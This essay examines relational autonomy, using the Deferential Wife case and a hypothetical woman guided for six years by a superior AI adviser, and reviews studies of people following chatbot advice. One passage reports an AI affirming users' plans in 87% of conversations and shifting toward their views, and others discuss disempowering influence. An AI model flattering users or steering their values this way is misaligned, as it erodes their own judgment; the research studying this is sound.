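# Relational Autonomy and Dependence on a Superior AI Adviser

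## What is relational autonomy, and what case will it be tested on?

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own motives, values and reasons. Relational autonomy is a family of views according to which social relationships help to cause autonomy or are part of what it is. Feminist philosophers developed most of these views from the 1980s onwards, in response to an older picture of the autonomous person as separate from other people and not needing them.

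Immanuel Kant used "autonomy" to mean the will's power to impose the moral law on itself. Most philosophers now discuss personal autonomy, a broader notion that applies to any part of a person's life, moral or not. John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns the ability to act without constraint, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic. A woman who acts on a hypnotist's suggestion may face no constraint and still not be acting on her own desire. Christman divides the usual conditions of autonomy into competence conditions, which cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether a desire really belongs to the person who has it, for instance because she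 has thought about it and stands by it.

Whether people count as autonomous affects whether others may decide things for them. Adults may make decisions for young children, who lack autonomy, but an autonomous adult is entitled to make her own mistakes. Christman therefore distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults must have on any plausible account, from autonomy as an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. A theorist who sets the standard for basic autonomy too high gives other people an excuse to make adults' decisions for them.

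### The complaint against the self-sufficient person

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces the ideal of needing no one to Aristotle, who thought self-sufficiency was essential to happiness. Kant urged his readers to use their own understanding "without direction from another" and treated feelings and inclinations as external to the will. In the twentieth century, the psychologists Abraham Maslow and Carl Rogers thought the most developed person was the most autonomous, by which they meant someone who does not depend on others. Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how moral judgment matures, put independence of judgment at the top of his scale. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg had described how men develop. She wrote that women's identity has as much to do with intimacy as with separation.

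The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* sets out two feminist objections to this picture of autonomy. The first is that the picture is false because it is "atomistic", abstracting a person from the relations in which every actual person lives. Annette Baier called people "second persons", heirs to the others who formed them and cared for them. The second is that the ideal itself is a poor one. Alison Jaggar and Lorraine Code doubted that a moral theory should promote self-sufficiency, the virtue of the "self-made man". And if being autonomous means repudiating close ties, and being a woman involves valuing them, then women lose the social and political standing that comes with being considered autonomous.

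Feminists have reasons to keep the concept of autonomy, although the ethics of care, which grew partly out of Gilligan's work, seemed to point toward dropping it. Keller (1997) reports the concern of care ethics' critics that embracing care too readily would reinforce women's traditional caretaking roles, in which women's autonomy has historically counted for little. Someone who gives up the concept also loses a way of describing what has gone wrong when a woman has learned to be subservient and is content with it, without anyone forcing her.

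So feminists kept the concept of autonomy but revised it. Catriona Mackenzie's chapter in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (Veltman and Piper 2014) is the fullest survey of the field. She explains that feminists kept the concept because women's emancipation requires some threshold level of autonomy, and gender oppression keeps women below it. She adds that relational theorists still hold that the rights, welfare and freedom of individuals matter and limit what groups may claim, but they think a person, including her identity and skills, is formed socially. In an often-quoted line, Jennifer Nedelsky wrote that if we ask what actually enables people to be autonomous, "the answer is not isolation, but relationships".

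According to the self-sufficient ideal, relying on an adviser's judgment for years in itself counts against a person's autonomy. Relational theorists think that whether it does depends on the kind of relationship and how it affects her.

### Causal or constitutive, procedural or substantive, local or global

Relational theorists disagree among themselves, and three distinctions sort out most of the disagreement.

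Causal and constitutive views of relational autonomy can disagree about a woman who is legally enslaved but whose powers of reflection are intact. On a causally relational view, relationships affect whether a person becomes or stays autonomous, as when parents and teachers get a child to think for herself, but they are not part of what autonomy is. Slavery usually wrecks the capacities that make up autonomy, but this woman still has them, so she may count as autonomous. On a constitutively relational view, relationships are part of the definition of autonomy, and clear thinking cannot make up for the wrong ones. Marina Oshana, who holds that autonomy requires actual power over the main affairs of one's life, denies that the enslaved woman is autonomous. To show that someone lacks autonomy, a critic must find damage in the person on a causal view, but can point to her situation on a constitutive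 one.

Paul Benson's example of an eighteen-year-old student shows how procedural and substantive accounts of autonomy differ. She excels in her studies and has plenty of friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. On a procedural account, an aim is autonomous if it has passed, or would pass, the right kind of reflection, whatever its content, so the student's regime is autonomous if she has thought about it and stands by it. On a strong substantive account, nobody can hold certain aims autonomously, because of their content. A theorist who excludes any aim that rests on measuring a woman's worth by her looks will exclude the student's, however long she has reflected on it. Weak substantive accounts fall in between. They require certain attitudes to oneself, such as self-respect,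 but do not rule out any aim because of its content. On these accounts, the regime itself would not stop the student from being autonomous, but her low opinion of herself might.

Benson objects to both sides. He argues that the student has absorbed the norms of fashion so deeply that she would not have resisted them even if she had watched herself absorbing them, so the procedural test permits the influence that worries people. He also objects that the strong substantive side confuses ruling oneself with ruling oneself rightly, since people often govern themselves badly.

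Autonomy can also be assessed at different scales. Local autonomy concerns one choice or desire, while global autonomy is the condition of a person over time. A smoker who cannot give up cigarettes but runs the rest of her life well lacks local autonomy with respect to smoking but has global autonomy. Mackenzie notes that, conversely, an addict who has lost control of his life as a whole may still be able to decide for himself whether to accept a particular medical treatment. She also recognises an intermediate level, that of a domain such as work or family, so a woman may make her own decisions at the office but be controlled by someone else at home.

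The distinctions do not always coincide. Procedural theorists usually hold a causally relational view, but Andrea Westlund defines autonomy as a disposition to answer to others for one's commitments. Her definition refers to other people, yet it puts no limit on what an autonomous person may want.

### The Deferential Wife

The case that has divided these theorists most comes from *Servility and self-respect* (Hill, 1991), a reprinted essay by the moral philosopher Thomas Hill that first appeared in *Women's Liberation*, a 1973 special issue of the philosophy journal *The Monist*. To Hill, there seems to be something morally defective about a submissive housewife, yet he asks what right anyone has to complain if the only interests she sacrifices are her own.

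Hill's Deferential Wife lives to serve her husband. She buys the clothes he likes and invites the guests he wants to see, and they make love whenever he is in the mood. When a more attractive job for him comes up in another city, she moves willingly, giving little weight to her own friends or her liking for the place. She does not do this in exchange for getting her way on other matters. Hill writes that "she tends not to form her own interests, values, and ideals", and that she ranks any she does form below his. She loves him and is happy, but her conduct is more than an expression of love, and she does not serve him in order to be happy. She agrees with the women's movement that women are at least the equals of men in mind and body, but she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family. Much of her happiness comes from thinking that she fills this role very well. She is proud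 of how she lives and does not think anyone is violating her rights.

Hill was more concerned with self-respect than with autonomy. Looking back in *Self-respect reconsidered*, he described the servile person as failing to appreciate her equal basic rights as a human being, either because she is unaware of them or because she values them too little. Philosophers of autonomy have since used the wife as a test case, and they have never agreed on whether she is autonomous.

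On Harry Frankfurt's account, a person is autonomous when she identifies wholeheartedly with the desire that moves her, and the wife seems to do so. Marilyn Friedman, a procedural theorist, allows that a preference for a subservient role can meet the threshold for autonomy if it reflects what a woman most deeply cares about, though she ranks such a woman below one who rejects the norms behind the role. Natalie Stoljar argues that the wife is not autonomous because she acts on a false norm that ties a woman's worth to her ability to please men. Susan Babbitt also denies that the wife is autonomous, but her reason casts doubt on better reflection as a remedy. She argues that even with full information, sound reasoning and a vivid imagination, the wife would still choose deference, because her sense of herself is made up of habitual servility.

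In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett (2023) stipulates that the wife faces no violence or ruinous divorce, and that deference is not merely the best of her bad options. He admits that this is unrealistic, since most women who enter unequal marriages choose among options that social norms have already made worse. But without the stipulation, the problem would lie in her circumstances, as it does for someone who hands her purse to a mugger, and the hard question about her own mind would not arise.

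Garnett then explains why the dispute is so stubborn. If self-government means government by a person's authentic self, the wife can be self-governing even though she defers, because human psychology is malleable enough for deference to be part of that self. She may value it, think it justified, and have acquired it through the same sort of upbringing that gives anyone their values. A theorist could instead set aside the authentic self and say that the wife lacks autonomy because her values are mistaken. He would then have to show that the good of tracking what is truly valuable is the same as the good of autonomy, or he would no longer be talking about autonomy. Somebody may yet show this. The first difficulty looks harder to avoid, because any test of authenticity that examines only the structure or history of a person's attitudes will count some deferential attitudes as authentic. Garnett's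 own solution is to look at the relation between the two people, which he thinks is one of rule.

Another argument for counting the wife as autonomous appeals to respect. Friedman fears that a demanding account will lead people to regard more of their fellows as failures at personhood, and that autonomy will again become an ideal only a privileged few can reach. Daventry (2020) argues in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* that anyone who uses disrespect as evidence against a theory of autonomy must know whom it would be disrespectful to leave out before knowing what autonomy is. Otherwise the objection assumes that the wife is autonomous, which is what is in dispute. Daventry adds that nobody rejects a strict moral theory because it is disrespectful to the many people who turn out to be wrongdoers. Daventry is right that this makes disrespect a weak reason for choosing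 one definition over another. A separate worry is what people will do to the wife once they have decided that she is not autonomous. Mackenzie replies that if social conditions have impaired someone's capacity to govern herself, that is a reason to reform the conditions and support her, but it doesn't follow that anyone may make her decisions for her.

### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Mackenzie, in Veltman and Piper's volume, thinks much of the dispute comes from treating autonomy as one thing with a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Her example is Oshana, who recognizes that a person under another's control lacks something important, but makes freedom from such control part of the definition of self-government. Oshana therefore has to deny self-government to people who plainly make plans and hold commitments of their own under severe constraint. Mackenzie instead separates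 autonomy into three dimensions, each of which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree.

| Dimension | What it involves | Conditions | Theorists who chiefly address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Having the freedom and opportunity to make and carry out choices that matter to one's life | Political and personal liberties; an adequate range of real options | Oshana, Joseph Raz |
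| Self-governance | Having the skills to make choices that express or fit one's considered sense of who one is | Competence; authenticity | Frankfurt, Friedman, Christman, Diana Meyers |
| Self-authorization | Regarding oneself as entitled to decide and to speak for oneself | Answerability to others; self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem; recognition by others | Westlund, Benson, Carolyn McLeod |

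Mackenzie also includes some theorists who care about content under self-governance. She lists Stoljar there, among those who count a grasp of the relevant norms as one of the competences a person needs. She also lists Benson for his earlier work, before he moved to the view that an autonomous agent must regard herself as fit to answer for what she does. For Mackenzie, competence includes emotional and social skills as well as reasoning. A person must be able to read her own emotions, imagine living otherwise, and come to know herself in conversation, since on Mackenzie's view people learn who they are largely by talking to others.

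The dimensions affect one another. A woman with few options may shrink her wishes to fit them, which damages her self-governance, and people who constantly meet with contempt find it hard to keep seeing themselves as entitled to decide. But a person can also have one dimension without the others. She may govern herself to some degree under severe oppression, while someone with every freedom and opportunity may fail to govern herself, or may never think of her life as hers to direct. Mackenzie thinks the purpose determines how much of each dimension a person needs. For democratic citizenship, she would set a high threshold for opportunities and quite a low one for skill in self-governance; for a hospital patient deciding about treatment, self-governance and self-authorization matter most.

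Mackenzie's three dimensions divide the question of whether the Deferential Wife is autonomous into separate questions. She may do well on self-governance if she has reflected on her role and stands by it. Her self-determination depends on whether she could leave, and with what money. She looks weakest on self-authorization because she counts her own interests for less than her husband's, though she defends her role with some confidence. Mackenzie concedes that the framework does not settle which account of each condition is correct. It also does not show whether a person who does well on one dimension and badly on another is autonomous overall, a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist views leaves open. Still, it is easier to argue about whether the wife could leave than about whether she is autonomous overall.

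### Lena and her adviser

Lena is another contented person. She lives where paid work is optional, so she has to choose how to spend her days. She has talked with an AI every day for six years. In the course of those conversations she took up building wooden boats, which has become the centre of her life.

The AI is a superior adviser, meaning that it judges more reliably than Lena does on most questions she brings to it, including many about her own life. For example, when predicting whether she will still value a given pursuit in a year, the AI is right 90% of the time and Lena is right 70% of the time. The AI does not lie to her or threaten her, and it gives its reasons when she asks.

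The figures deserve some caution because they only cover predictions, such as whether Lena will still care about boats next spring, and not whether boats are worth years of her life. The AI also talks with her every day, so it can help make its own forecasts come true. Lena's own record of 70% is decent, so she is a fair judge of herself, though the AI is a better one.

Like the Deferential Wife, Lena is content, nobody coerces her, and she has formed her aims inside one long relationship. The differences matter more. The wife puts her husband's wishes ahead of her own, whereas the AI advises Lena on what would suit her. More often than not, the AI knows better than Lena what she will value, but nothing in Hill's story suggests that the husband knows this better than his wife. Also, nobody brought Lena up to think that her role is to serve. This last difference makes her case unfamiliar to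 relational theorists, who designed their accounts largely to explain how oppression damages autonomy. A theorist who still thinks something is wrong in Lena's case has to explain it without appealing to oppression.

We can grant that Lena has basic autonomy and should keep making her own decisions, and still ask whether the boats are her own aim and whether she still governs her life as a whole. The answers could differ, since she might have chosen the boats knowingly in the first year and then gradually stopped deciding much of anything. On Mackenzie's map, she starts with an advantage that few people in the feminist literature have, because she has free time and a wide choice of things to do with it. On the rest of the map, four facts about her could count for or against her autonomy.

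- She may or may not be able to explain the aim herself. If her sister wants to know why it is boats and not the cello, Lena might give reasons that she has tried out at the bench and would argue for. Or she might manage only that the AI thought boats would suit her.
- The AI may only talk, or it may also act on her affairs: order the timber, move her money, arrange her week and turn down invitations on her behalf.
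- Someone can alter the AI, and it matters who. The provider, the company that runs it, can change or withdraw it. Lena might have a say in that, or the adviser she wakes up to tomorrow might be a different one without anyone having consulted her.
- Her other company is unknown. She might spend her afternoons in a boatyard among people who think her hull is badly planned and tell her so, or the AI might be the only one with whom she has seriously discussed how to live since the talks began.

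## Do people already let AI guide how they live?

Lena is invented, but many real people ask a chatbot what to do with their lives, and researchers have begun to record what happens next. Their findings can concern three different effects, which are easy to confuse. A person may follow an AI's advice about how to word an apology without changing what she cares about. She may take up a new aim because of the AI, as Lena did with boats, and still judge as well as before. Or she may become worse at judging for herself.

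Researchers have measured several times whether people follow AI advice, over periods from a few minutes to three weeks. They have also measured whether people's opinions change, but hardly anyone has checked whether people adopt new aims. The evidence that people lose skills comes mainly from medicine and from questionnaires, and none of it concerns judgment about one's own life.

### How many people ask, and what they ask for

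More than a billion people use conversational AI each month, according to *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026). Only a small part of their messages is about how to live. The best figure comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), it sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they themselves should do, for instance whether to take a job or move across the world. Health made up 27% of such requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and money 11%. Claude's users are not typical of the public, and a small share of conversations can still involve many people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up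 to a fifth of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish requests that treat the AI as an oracle, which supplies the verdict or decision, from requests for help in reaching one. Someone who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" is treating the AI as an oracle, while someone who asks for ways to identify fitness goals still has to choose the goals herself.

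To see how these habits change, the researchers built a tool that let 52 American users of ChatGPT or Claude analyse their own chat histories. Another AI model sorted the 140,834 messages, which were sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among personal questions, the odds that a given person's message was an oracle request rose by about 40% a year. The number of oracle requests per person more than doubled each year, but total AI use per person also roughly doubled. As a share of all messages, oracle requests stayed roughly flat, partly because people asked the AI to write personal messages for them less often.

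The participants had underestimated how often they made oracle requests. After seeing the analysis, many were surprised and unhappy, and said they meant to make fewer. So someone could plausibly stop making their own decisions gradually, without noticing. But the sample was small and far from random, because the researchers recruited people who already used AI for personal matters, and most of those who qualified never finished the study. In an older public collection of chats, from April 2023 to May 2024, the overall share of oracle requests did not rise. The researchers also counted only requests, and people who ask AI for a decision may ignore its answer.

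### Following the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, ran a randomized trial to test whether people follow a chatbot's advice. Luettgau and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British people, who each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the AI's advice. People followed advice slightly more often when the model had their personal details (77.7% against 73.6%). Those with the most serious problems followed it least, but 62% of them still did. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice.

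The researchers detected no lasting benefit from discussing a problem with the AI. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Participants who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who ignored it, but so did people in the hobby group who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps people who were ready to make a change were more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

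The well-known 75% figure should be discounted somewhat because it relies on self-reports, and 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice. Their answer is plausible, since the hobby chats did contain suggestions, but the gap between the groups is only 16 points. The model was also a May 2024 version, not a superior adviser, so the well-being result is weak evidence of how Lena would fare with hers.

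When real money was at stake, advice made no detectable difference to how much people chose to give to charity. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study involved 572 people, including the human advisers. Participants rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they chose to give an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

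The transcripts suggest this was because the AI mostly went along with what people already planned. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When advisers named a sum, the AI and the humans named almost the same one, about £36. Yet when the researchers put the decision directly to the model, with no user to talk to, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so it had moved towards the user in conversation. Since the AI gave people little advice that differed from their own plans, this experiment is weak evidence that people resist advice they would not have given themselves.

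### Why moral advice moves people

To test whether advice leads people to new judgments, an experimenter has to control which judgment the advice supports. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) did this in three experiments in Britain, reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They wanted to know whether people change their judgments because they find the AI's reasons good or because they defer to it, though a person can do some of both. To defer is to adopt a judgment because of its source, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons.

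The dilemmas were everyday ones. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would fetch $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of the scale than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI.

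In the second experiment, 490 people tried out the adviser before reading its advice on a dilemma. They first answered the dilemma themselves, then asked their own questions of "AdviceAI", which the researchers had set up to be either useful or useless. When asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated this version as terrible. Everyone then read sensible advice on the original dilemma, attributed to AdviceAI, and answered again. Their answers shifted by 18.5 points on average, and those who had used the useless version shifted about as much as the others.

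Such a result could mean that people ignore the adviser and weigh its reasons, so the third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons. Everyone received advice to take the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for it, another read only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma, and the rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. Advice with sensible reasons had no more effect than advice without reasons. Together, those two groups moved about eight points towards the selfish option, from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale where 50 was fully altruistic. The absurd reasons moved people about seven points towards the altruistic option.

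Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately when deciding whether to defer to an adviser. The adviser's record does not sway them, and giving good reasons for a recommendation makes it no more persuasive. People check each answer for obvious nonsense and, if they find none, move towards whatever it recommends. The researchers call this a heuristic of "this advice seems good enough" and think it a poor way to approach moral questions. They also report that Krügel and colleagues, in an independent study using a life-and-death dilemma, found that adding a justification made advice no more persuasive.

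The finding that reasons added nothing may not show that people deferred. The restated dilemma in the bare condition mentioned the $300 offer, and the extra money is the main reason for selling online, so participants could have supplied that reason themselves. They were also judging a stranger's problem and answered moments after reading the advice. But if they did defer, Lena's adviser does not owe its influence to being right 90% of the time. Someone who accepts each plausible answer would follow a mediocre adviser almost as readily, at least until its mistakes became obvious. Six years of experience might teach Lena to be choosier than a few exchanges can.

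Reasons seem to matter more when people choose whom to ask. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire on values to build three AI advisers for each of 121 British and American participants. For example, someone who cares more about the people close to her than about achievement might have to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. One adviser tells her to go to the party because being there shows that she cares. The second tells her to go because it will strengthen her reputation. The third tells her to stay at home because looking after a friendship also means not overextending herself.

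Over eight such dilemmas, participants picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite option 40% of the time, the one that matched them on both counts 31%, and the one that matched only their verdict 29%. People seem to want an adviser that shares their values but disagrees with their choice. But the researchers inferred each participant's preferred option from the questionnaire and did not ask what they would have done, so some who chose the dissenting adviser may have agreed with it.

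Park and colleagues then asked which adviser, if any, participants would use for new tasks, and the preference for the dissenting adviser faded. Participants also turned down every adviser more often as the AI's role grew, in 12% of choices when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The choices were hypothetical and made in a session of about 20 minutes. Still, people evidently see a difference between an AI that only advises them and one that moves their money, and Lena's case left open which kind she had.

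### Taking up new aims

People who follow advice may be pursuing aims they already had, such as keeping a job or a friend. None of the experiments so far asked participants whether they wanted anything new afterwards.

There is better evidence that talking to an AI changes opinions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a study in which a chatbot's writing suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed in their text and the opinions they held. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short exchanges with ChatGPT cut belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that had not faded significantly two months later. If one conversation can change a belief for that long, six years of them could plausibly change what someone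 lives for, but nobody has shown that changes like giving up a conspiracy theory predict changes like taking up boatbuilding.

Daily contact changes how people see an AI adviser. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The AI had access to earlier conversations or a survey-based profile for some participants, and had no information about others. Repeated exposure contributed more than personalisation to changes in how competent and useful people found the AI and how close they felt to it. Asking the AI for advice could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other people. Because the researchers set each day's topic, the trial was very unlikely to detect anyone taking up a new pursuit.

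Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to find out whether people's values stay their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used automated tools to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Deference alone does not count, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to defer.

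The researchers could rarely tell what someone's values were from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who keeps asking the AI whether she is a good person, and treats its answers as authoritative, shows this potential even if the answers don't mislead her. Each kind of severe potential appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

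Signs of actual disempowerment were much rarer. Users had apparently taken on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages the AI drafted and then came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgments had become inauthentic.

That zero is less reassuring than it looks because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, people who regret following the AI may never return to tell it so. Contented people are even harder to detect. The method relies heavily on regret and resentment to identify choices that were not true to a person's values, and someone who has absorbed the AI's values and is happy with them will express neither. The Deferential Wife would not show up in such data, and Lena probably wouldn't either.

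The same researchers also studied conversations that users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that year, but they could not establish why. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers suggest this may mean that short-term approval is a poor guide for training an AI, but they acknowledge that people may simply have a lasting wish to defer.

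### Losing the ability to judge

Sharma and colleagues deliberately measured outcomes rather than capacities. On their view, someone can act against her values in one conversation without losing any skills, and a sailor who can no longer steer by the stars has lost nothing relevant to what they measure as long as he has GPS. Cheng and colleagues worry that oracle requests may weaken the capacity for judgment, but they did not measure this.

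Bengio and colleagues review evidence that people lose skills when they use AI. Like Christman, they make autonomy depend on competence and authenticity, but also on the freedom to act on one's choices. In the study most relevant to competence, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began working with it. In another study, with 666 participants, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking, but this could be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. In a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, though this doesn't show that they had lost the ability to judge for themselves.

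The tumour result is the most worrying, because doctors' performance changed after only a few months, but it may not apply to Lena. A doctor who stops searching scans for tumours loses practice at a narrow task with right answers. Lena still gets some practice whenever she spends a day on a hull and notices whether she enjoyed it. But she may be losing practice at working out what to do next before anyone tells her.

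Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI can affect people's thinking skills, how they form beliefs and preferences, and how they act on decisions, with effects that vary by person and use. Some of these effects are good, since AI can make difficult subjects easier to understand. But Bengio and colleagues also find major gaps in the evidence. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people who use AI, little access to records of real use, and hardly any long-term studies. This makes it hard to tell a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how someone decides. Four weeks is long for an experiment in this field, and the four-week experiment in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured psychosocial outcomes such as loneliness.

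Cheng and colleagues collected chat histories spanning almost four years, but these show only what people asked for. To learn how six years of advice affected Lena's judgment, someone would have had to test her when she started using the adviser and again now, each time asking her to predict, without the AI's help, which pursuits she would still value in a year. She is right 70% of the time today, but she might have been right 60% or 80% of the time before. None of these researchers has tested anyone this way.

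## Is it enough that she endorses her aims, or does their content matter?

Even with a full record of how Lena's judgment changed, we could not tell whether the boats are her own aim without an account of what makes an aim a person's own. Procedural theorists look at how she reflects on the aim, or would reflect if she tried. Their critics reply that a person can reflect carefully using standards that someone else gave her. Some of these critics ask whether she can recognise what matters, while others look at the content of the aim.

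### Three tests of reflection

Marilyn Friedman requires the least of Lena. On her view, a person acts autonomously when she acts on wants or values that are important to her and that she has reflected on and endorsed. After reflecting on a want, she may commit to it wholeheartedly, commit to it half-heartedly or reject it. She also needs significant alternatives, and enough skill to keep acting on what she values when something gets in the way. But the reflection can be slight. It need not be conscious, and feelings and imagination can count. "Practically any self-reflective reaffirmation will do," Friedman writes, in a line Paul Benson quotes in his chapter for Veltman and Piper.

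Friedman applies this threshold to a woman who stays with a violent husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Friedman thinks coercion makes it less likely that the woman's choice reflects what she really cares about. But the choice may still reflect that, and if it does, it is autonomous. The woman may even foresee that staying will leave her with less autonomy later, and decide that her faith matters more.

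If she is autonomous, Lena is too, because Lena meets the conditions that Friedman considers sufficient for autonomy. Nobody threatens her, and she has plenty of other things to do with her time. She often stops to look over a half-planked hull and is glad to be building it, and she has kept going when planks split.

Diana Meyers asks for more. She distinguishes doing what one wants from doing what one really wants, and she thinks a person works out what she really wants by using skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. In Meyers's view, the authentic self takes shape and keeps changing as a person uses these skills, rather than lying hidden until someone finds it. Lena uses the skills of self-discovery when she notices that she is calm at the bench and restless at parties. Self-definition is deciding which of these tendencies to encourage, and so what sort of person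 to become. She needs self-direction to carry out the decision, for instance by keeping her mornings free for the boat when her friends think this odd.

In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, Meyers lists seven groups of skills: introspection, communication, memory, imagination, reasoning, looking after oneself when things go wrong, and resisting pressure to conform. Communication skills include benefiting from other people's advice, so Lena may be exercising her autonomy when she talks to the AI.

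People can be better at some of these skills than at others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Meyers's view implies that Western women are brought up to be sensitive to feelings, which tends to help with self-discovery but hinder self-definition and self-direction, and that the reverse is likely for men. Meyers also separates episodic autonomy, the capacity to decide well in a particular situation, from programmatic autonomy, the capacity to decide major questions such as whether to become a mother or pursue a career. A girl who learns that marriage is the only serious option may become very good at everyday decisions without ever deciding what to do with her life.

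Lena makes hundreds of small decisions about each boat, so she gets plenty of practice at episodic autonomy. She has programmatic autonomy about the boats only if she used her own skills to decide whether to spend years on them. She could have done this with the AI's help, by recalling what she had loved before and imagining a life without boats, but her craftsmanship does not show that she did. Meyers describes a woman who brings creativity, tenacity and self-esteem to raising perfect children or writing great novels, all by other people's standards, and never considers whether this life expresses who she is. Meyers thinks such a woman may be acting admirably, but not autonomously.

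John Christman looks at an aim's history. He originally held that a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. His later test requires that she would not be alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. She is alienated if she judges the desire negatively or reacts against it emotionally. She need not actually reflect, but she must be able to reflect critically and to form intentions that she can act on. Factors such as manipulation, mental illness or too little exposure to alternatives must not distort her reflection.

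Christman allows that a person can be self-governing even if she did not choose the events that gave her an aim. In Veltman and Piper, he imagines two athletic women, Abby and Bernice, who can no longer walk after accidents. Abby grieves, then returns to writing and becomes an accomplished author. Bernice drinks and never stops resenting what happened. Christman adds a condition to his account to explain why Abby seems more self-governing. Writing reinforces Abby's sense that being a writer is worthwhile, which gives her a reason to go on. Bernice gets no such support from her new life.

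Lena could come closer than most people to carrying out Christman's test. Most of us can only guess how we came by our aims, but she can read her old conversations if the AI has kept them. Suppose she finds one from the first year in which she complained of having nothing to show for her days, and the AI suggested a weekend course in a boatyard. If she is amused and grateful, and every boat since has made her surer that she wants to be a boatbuilder, she passes this test as well.

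Lena could fail the test if she read the same transcripts and found that she had kept asking about the cello while the AI kept changing the subject. But a contented person with a long and open history of advice can meet the conditions for autonomy that Friedman, Meyers and Christman set.

### When the adviser supplies the standards

Benson's main objection to Christman uses the example of a student who worries a great deal about her looks. Fashion norms give her both a desire to change her hair and body and a standard for judging her desires. If she asks whether magazines and friends harmed her by teaching her to care so much about her appearance, she already believes that appearance matters a great deal. It therefore seems to her that they taught her something true, and she isn't alienated from what she learned.

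Natalie Stoljar thinks the problem is worse when people lower their hopes to fit their circumstances. In Jon Elster's standard example, a fox decides he does not want the grapes after finding that he cannot reach them. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, Stoljar considers girls who come to prefer domestic roles because their families leave nothing else open to them. An ambition they cannot pursue would frustrate these girls. Dropping it removes the frustration, along with any alienation that Christman's test could detect. So on his account, their adapted preference may be the autonomous one.

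Procedural theorists can answer that some influences, such as hypnosis, manipulation and coercive persuasion, spoil reflection. Stoljar agrees that this answer may keep many adapted preferences from counting as autonomous, but thinks it requires these theorists to give up their neutrality about values. They cannot distinguish coercion from a hard choice, or say which alternatives a person should have encountered, without some view of what people are owed.

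The same difficulty would arise with Lena's adviser. If it had told her about boats, gardens and choirs but never about politics, we couldn't decide whether she had met enough alternatives just by counting them, because we would also need to know which omissions mattered.

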